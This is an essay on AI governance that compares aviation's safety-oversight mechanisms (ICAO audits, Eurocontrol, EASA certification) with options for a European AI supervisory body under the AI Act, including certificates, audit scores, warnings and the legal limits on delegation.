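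Aviation improved its standards largely because failures were visible. A crash leaves wreckage for investigators to examine, and they usually publish a report. When hiring software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant and the employer may never find out. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident can protect many later flights, whereas a provider may replace an AI model within months, before anyone understands how it failed.

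Aviation is also introducing AI first in functions such as suggesting a cruising altitude, which limits the harm if immature tests miss a fault. The AI Act doesn't require hiring software to start with similarly limited functions, and a provider can sell it to any number of employers at once.

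## Which aviation mechanisms a European AI body could use

Even with reliable tests, a European AI body without enforcement power would need others to act on its results. ICAO relies on governments that can keep airlines out of their countries, and Eurocontrol relies on control towers and on states that can detain aircraft. The AI body could copy their methods only if someone in Europe has a similar power and a reason to use it.

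### Proposals for an AI agency

Stix describes two possible roles for a European AI agency besides coordinating and investigating. As an analyser, it would collect data and point out problems. If outside assessments of one type of AI system were slow, for example, it could recommend appointing more notified bodies. As a developer, it would draft policy, for instance by proposing additions to the list of high-risk AI uses. An agency could combine several roles, and none of them requires the power to impose fines. Stix also warns that institutions are hard to change, so a weak first design could last.

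*Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (Pavlidis, 2024) proposes a stronger agency modelled on banking supervision, in which the European Central Bank supervises the riskiest institutions and national authorities supervise the rest. The AI agency would supervise high-risk entities directly, support national supervisors, and have powers over standards, monitoring and enforcement. Pavlidis expects objections about national sovereignty, red tape and the effect on innovation, and suggests leaving most supervision with the member states.

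According to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*, members of the European Parliament wanted an AI office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, but conservative members had resisted earlier plans for an AI agency because of the cost. The AI Act instead created the AI Office inside the European Commission. After the Act became law, Pavlidis (2025) argued in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* that a stronger agency could make policy more coherent, assess risks better and help the EU secure its technological sovereignty.

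In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) are more worried about political independence. They point out that in 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under its digital markets law after the United States threatened tariffs. They would turn an existing EU agency for health and digital programmes into one that investigates and audits the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models, and enforces the law against them.

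Zenner and Koomen also reject a German commission's 2019 proposal for a digital markets agency that would only gather information. They say Europe's problem is "an inability to act, not an absence of information". This is a serious objection to an AI body without enforcement power, but how far it applies depends on why authorities fail to act. An authority without AI specialists could use the body's test results, but one unwilling to confront a company would probably ignore them.

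Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries' supervision of AI, mainly for the most capable general-purpose models. States could ban imports from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. In one version, a country would have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating with each other. ICAO has no such requirement, so a country can admit an airline that the EU has banned without penalty under ICAO's rules.

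Two plans from late 2026 rely on voluntary cooperation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and board oversight, and to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

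Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as telling companies to police themselves. The accord resembles the audits airlines run through their trade association more than ICAO's audits of states. An airline that fails its industry audit can lose its membership and its partners, but nobody has to stop buying from an AI company that drops out of the accord. The companies may worry more about legislation, since the White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

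The British government wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. One of the Compact's four aims is for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute also offers companies independent evaluations of their models. So far the government has only asked companies to be open, and has not explained who would act if a company or country ignored the Compact.

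### Five mechanisms compared

The table sets out what made each aviation mechanism work and whether AI supervision in Europe has the same advantage.

| Mechanism | What made it work in aviation | Does AI in Europe have this? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply or declare | Foreign authorities could refuse pilots and aircraft below the minimum | Barely. States cannot opt out of the AI Act, and providers have few standards to depart from | Detailed public declarations by providers, and buyers who check them |
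| Scored audits of authorities | States agreed to admit auditors, who used one list of questions | Not yet. Many authorities are new, and states organise them differently | A legal duty to accept audits, and enough staff to carry them out |
| Published warnings | Other governments could restrict the state's airlines | In part. Authorities can act against products but cannot reject another state's certificates | A deadline for a named authority to respond |
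| Market-access penalties | Airlines wanted foreign routes, and each government controlled access to its own airports | Yes for products, hardly at all between member states | Decisions that apply across the EU |
| Indispensable service | Airlines could not fly without air traffic control | No | A certificate that the law requires before sale |

### Declarations and audit scores

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a treaty organisation for AI, with ICAO as one model. Huang argues that ICAO achieved near-universal adoption of its standards "not through sanctions" but by making states declare where they departed from the standards, which exposed them to peer scrutiny.

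ICAO's audits found that many states had no effective system for declaring differences from ICAO standards, which casts doubt on this account. Declarations probably helped mainly because other governments could act on them, for example by refusing entry to captains licensed below the ICAO minimum.

In Europe, the declarations would have to come from providers. The AI Act already requires providers to issue a declaration of conformity that lists the harmonised standards they used, and for most high-risk systems the public can read a copy of the declaration in the EU database. But an employer comparing two hiring systems would not learn which parts of a standard each provider had skipped, or what the provider had done instead.

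The EU could require providers to list every departure from a standard and explain how they still comply with the law. Buyers would also need a reason to read the list. Once a standard on data quality exists, for example, public hospitals could refuse to buy hiring software whose provider had departed from it without a good explanation.

A European AI body could audit national authorities only once member states had designated them. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities that the Act requires, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A week before the August 2025 deadline, most states were still behind schedule (*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*).

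Comparing states will also be difficult because they divide the work differently. Spain created a central AI agency, while Finland spread supervision across its existing sector regulators. Suppose a country has ten supervisors, nine of which score 90 per cent while the tenth does no inspections and scores zero. The national average is still 81 per cent, even though nobody is checking one sector. The body would therefore have to publish a score for each authority.

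Data protection offers some evidence that audits are needed. Zenner and Koomen report that in 2024 the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. These countries differ in size and in how many companies they host, so the numbers do not prove that any authority was lax. But the authorities all apply the same EU law, and an auditor could find out why some issue so many more fines than others.

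EU law could oblige AI supervisors to accept audits, as it already obliges aviation authorities to accept EASA's inspections. The auditing body would then avoid ICAO's problem with postponed visits. ICAO's scores rose faster for laws and manuals than for inspections, so an AI supervisor that has never examined a product should not be able to earn a high score with good paperwork.

### Whether one member state can refuse another's certified AI

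When ICAO publishes a significant safety concern about a state, any other government can restrict that state's airlines. An EU country has much less freedom to respond to a warning about another member state's AI supervision.

Under the AI Act, a certificate from a notified body in Vienna is also valid in Lisbon. Portugal cannot demand a second assessment just because it distrusts the Austrian authorities. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) warned that such complete harmonisation could prevent member states from adopting legitimate AI policies of their own.

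The final Act lets states give workers more protection when employers use AI, so Portugal could limit how employers use software that ranks applicants. But Portugal could not keep the software off the market merely because it came from a country with a weak supervisor.

A state can still act against a particular AI system if it has evidence that the system breaks the rules or puts people at risk. If another state or the Commission objects to a provisional ban, the Commission decides within six months whether the ban is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the state that imposed the ban must lift it.

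In the single market, a dispute over a product ends in one decision for all member states. Several Asian governments restricted Thai airlines at once because each could act without asking the others. EU states cannot pressure a weak AI supervisor in the same way.

EU aviation law offers a partial substitute by letting EASA recommend that other countries stop recognising faulty certificates. The EU could give its AI body a similar right, but this would help only with systems that have certificates from notified bodies. If a provider has assessed its own hiring software, there is no such certificate, and authorities have to act against the software itself.

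### A service that providers need

A European AI body could also try to make itself useful, as Eurocontrol did. It could lend small companies computing power, or keep a secret set of job applications on which they could test their hiring software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, already allows the AI Office to run a regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises. In a sandbox, companies develop and test AI under a regulator's guidance, and small companies get priority.

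Services like these would give the body regular contact with providers and help it learn how their systems fail. But they would mostly attract companies that already want to comply. A provider that did not use them would lose some help but could still sell its product, whereas an airline cannot cross Europe without air traffic control. AI companies have no such technical dependence on a European body, so the law would have to create it by requiring the body's certificate.

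### The certificate as a gate

ICAO audits states and does not certify products, so even after its worst finding, an airline can keep flying until a government intervenes. A body whose certificate is legally required for a sale has much more power, because it can block the sale by withholding the certificate, without having to prove a violation or impose a fine.

A provider can lose a lot of money when the body withholds a certificate. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and expects to sell €10 million of a new face recognition system each month. If the body withholds the certificate for six months, the company loses or postpones €60 million in sales, which equals the largest fine the Act would allow for breaking the rules for high-risk systems. This comparison somewhat overstates the certificate's effect, since the company may recover some of the sales later but would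 never get a fine back. However, authorities rarely impose the maximum fine, and a company can delay paying by going to court, whereas a withheld certificate gives it more reason to hurry.

Europe does not require independent approval for most high-risk AI before it is sold or used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

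Outside assessment will also be required in fewer cases over time, because Europe's AI rules let good standards partly replace it. The stadium company will no longer need a notified body once it can follow a complete set of standards, whereas an airliner needs EASA's certificate however good the specifications are.

The EU would therefore have to require outside assessment for more systems, such as hiring software, to give an AI body real influence through certificates. This would be expensive and could delay useful products, particularly if there were too few assessors. The July amendment instead postponed the high-risk rules and was meant to lower the cost of complying with them, so legislators seem unlikely to add a large new requirement soon.

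The EU would also have to decide who issues the certificates. Providers choose and pay their notified body, which gives them a reason to look for a lenient one. A single public body would end competition for clients, but every provider would have to wait in the same queue. A provider wrongly refused a certificate could not apply elsewhere, so the body would need a quick appeal procedure.

In either case, an authority with enforcement power would still have to stop providers that sold without a certificate. But the violation would be easy to prove, because an inspector would have to show only that the certificate is missing, not that the software is unfair or inaccurate.

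### A design that audits, scores and warns

Under the more modest design, the EU would create a body that only audits notified bodies and national supervisors. It would score them and publish warnings, as ICAO does with states.

The body audits a notified body in Vienna, which has certified the stadium company's software. The notified body satisfactorily answers 88 of 100 questions about its staff and procedures. Having learned from the Boeing 737 MAX, the auditors also retest 20 of the AI systems the notified body had certified, and five fail. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent, but even the lower figure is a reason to doubt the notified body's judgement.

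The table shows what could happen next. The body's own steps are hypothetical and include a 15-day limit taken from ICAO. The other authorities' powers come from the AI Act.

| Situation | Who can act | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The body sends its findings to Vienna and allows 15 days for a reply | The notified body can correct its work and reassess the five systems | The body publishes a warning |
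| The warning is public | Austria's notifying authority must investigate if it has good reason for doubt, and can suspend or withdraw the designation | The notified body continues to issue certificates |
| Austria has not solved the problem | The Commission can investigate and ask Austria to act. If Austria does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself | The certificates remain valid throughout the EU |
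| The five systems are still in use | Market surveillance authorities can examine each system in their own country and order corrections or a withdrawal | The systems stay on sale |
| Austria is breaking EU law | The Commission can take it to the Court of Justice | Only the warning remains |

If nobody acts, the stadium company can keep selling its software in all 27 countries. Some customers may see the warning and choose a competitor. But a football club that wants to keep out banned fans may care more about price, and the people the software wrongly identifies do not choose the supplier.

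The Commission has the power to end the stalemate, but it may not want to use it. Zenner and Koomen argue that it hesitates to take member states to court because it needs their support on other matters. A decision against the notified body also would not stop all sales at once. Properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months after the designation ends if another notified body takes responsibility and the provider's national authority sees no risk.

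A warning about a national supervisor would have even less direct effect. If the Portuguese authority had never inspected any hiring software, the body could publish this, and opposition politicians or newspapers might take it up. The Portuguese government would then have to find money for inspectors. No other country can take over supervision in Portugal, although Spain's authority could inspect the Lisbon company's software where Spanish employers use it. This may be the nearest European equivalent of a foreign government checking an airline for itself, and it works best for products with customers in several countries.

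Legislators could strengthen the design without giving the body the power to fine. They could require the Commission to decide whether to act within 90 days of receiving a warning, and to publish its reasons if it decides not to. The decision would stay with an institution that answers to the European Parliament, but the Commission would find it harder to ignore a warning.

Another option is a default rule, under which a notified body that received a warning would lose its right to issue new certificates after 90 days unless the Commission decided otherwise. ICAO's standards take effect in a similar way unless a majority of states object, and Trager and colleagues use the same idea when they make enforcement a condition of certification. The rule would solve the problem of inaction, but the AI body's warning could then put a company out of business in this field, which would in effect give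 the AI body enforcement power.

### How much discretion an EU agency may have

The *Meroni* doctrine, which keeps EASA from making laws, would also limit designs for a European AI body. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme for sharing the cost of imported scrap metal. The Italian steel company Meroni challenged the scheme's levies. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that courts must be able to review the use of delegated powers, and that these powers may not include wide discretion to make policy.

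The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. Britain had objected to a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict short selling (a way of betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it. According to Zenner and Koomen, an agency may therefore have some discretion, but the line between carrying out policy and making it is still unclear.

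A European AI body should be able to conduct audits and publish warnings with little difficulty, because neither binds anyone. It could also issue certificates, as EASA does for aircraft designs. But EASA works from detailed specifications, while the AI Act and its draft standards leave far more open, including how large a gap between groups of applicants is acceptable.

The vaguer the standards are, the legally riskier it is for the EU to delegate certification. Suppose the body refuses to certify hiring software because the software shortlists men more often than similarly qualified women. If the Commission had set a limit on this gap, the body would only have to measure whether the software exceeded it. Without a limit, the body would be deciding for itself how much inequality Europe should tolerate, and the provider could argue in court that no agency may make that choice.

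The EU could avoid most of this problem by giving the task to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. But the Commission also negotiates trade deals, so it may come under pressure to approve a foreign company's product. An independent agency would be better protected from that pressure but could exercise less discretion. Changing the EU treaties could give an agency both independence and more discretion, though every member state would have to ratify the change. Zenner and Koomen leave treaty change to the last of their three steps.

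### Access to AI systems

An auditor also needs access to the systems it judges. The White House accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors, and Britain relies largely on developers' goodwill. Both arrangements may work while companies want to reassure the public, but they are less dependable when a company has found something that could delay a profitable release.

A required certificate solves much of this problem before a product goes on sale. A provider that withholds its data or model from the assessor does not get the certificate, so the assessor does not need the power to search its offices. A body that audited only the assessors would need a separate legal right to read their files and retest the systems they approved. For software that providers assess themselves, it would have to work with a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents.

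Legal access is of little use without staff who can understand what they see. The July amendment calls for enough permanent AI Office staff with technical expertise, but gives no number. Zenner and Koomen report that the Commission is 76 per cent short of the staff it needs to supervise companies under its digital markets law. They also warn that regulators without their own specialists rely on outside experts who may have undisclosed ties to the companies under investigation. ICAO borrows auditors from national aviation authorities, but an AI body could not easily do the same while national AI authorities are short of specialists.

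Developers also have a legitimate concern about secrecy. Trager and colleagues would let national regulators deal with local companies so that states cannot use an international organisation to obtain the companies' technology. A European body could address this concern by testing valuable models on the provider's own computers, as long as the body's staff controlled the test, because the provider might otherwise substitute a better-behaved version.

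### Providers outside Europe

The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there. It assesses the company's own product, whereas the American aviation rating judges a company by its home country's supervisor. Assessing the product is fairer but requires more work. Under the plan of Trager and colleagues, a careful Canadian company could lose access to other markets if Canada's supervision was inadequate, much as well-run Thai airlines suffered for their aviation authority's failings.

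The Act allows the EU to agree to accept assessments by organisations in other countries. If it did, rating foreign supervisors would become more useful, because European authorities would rely on foreign assessors as they once relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. An audit body could check those assessors and retest some of the products they had passed.

Keeping an AI system out of Europe is harder than keeping out an airline. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it. But an employer in Lyon can open an account with a foreign AI hiring service that has no certificate and no office in Europe. French authorities can take action against the employer only after someone notices that it is using the service.

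How well the threat of exclusion works also depends on who would lose more. A foreign company selling hiring software faces European competitors and would probably comply to keep its customers. If thousands of European businesses had built their products on a company's model, that company would have a stronger bargaining position, because excluding it would disrupt those businesses too.
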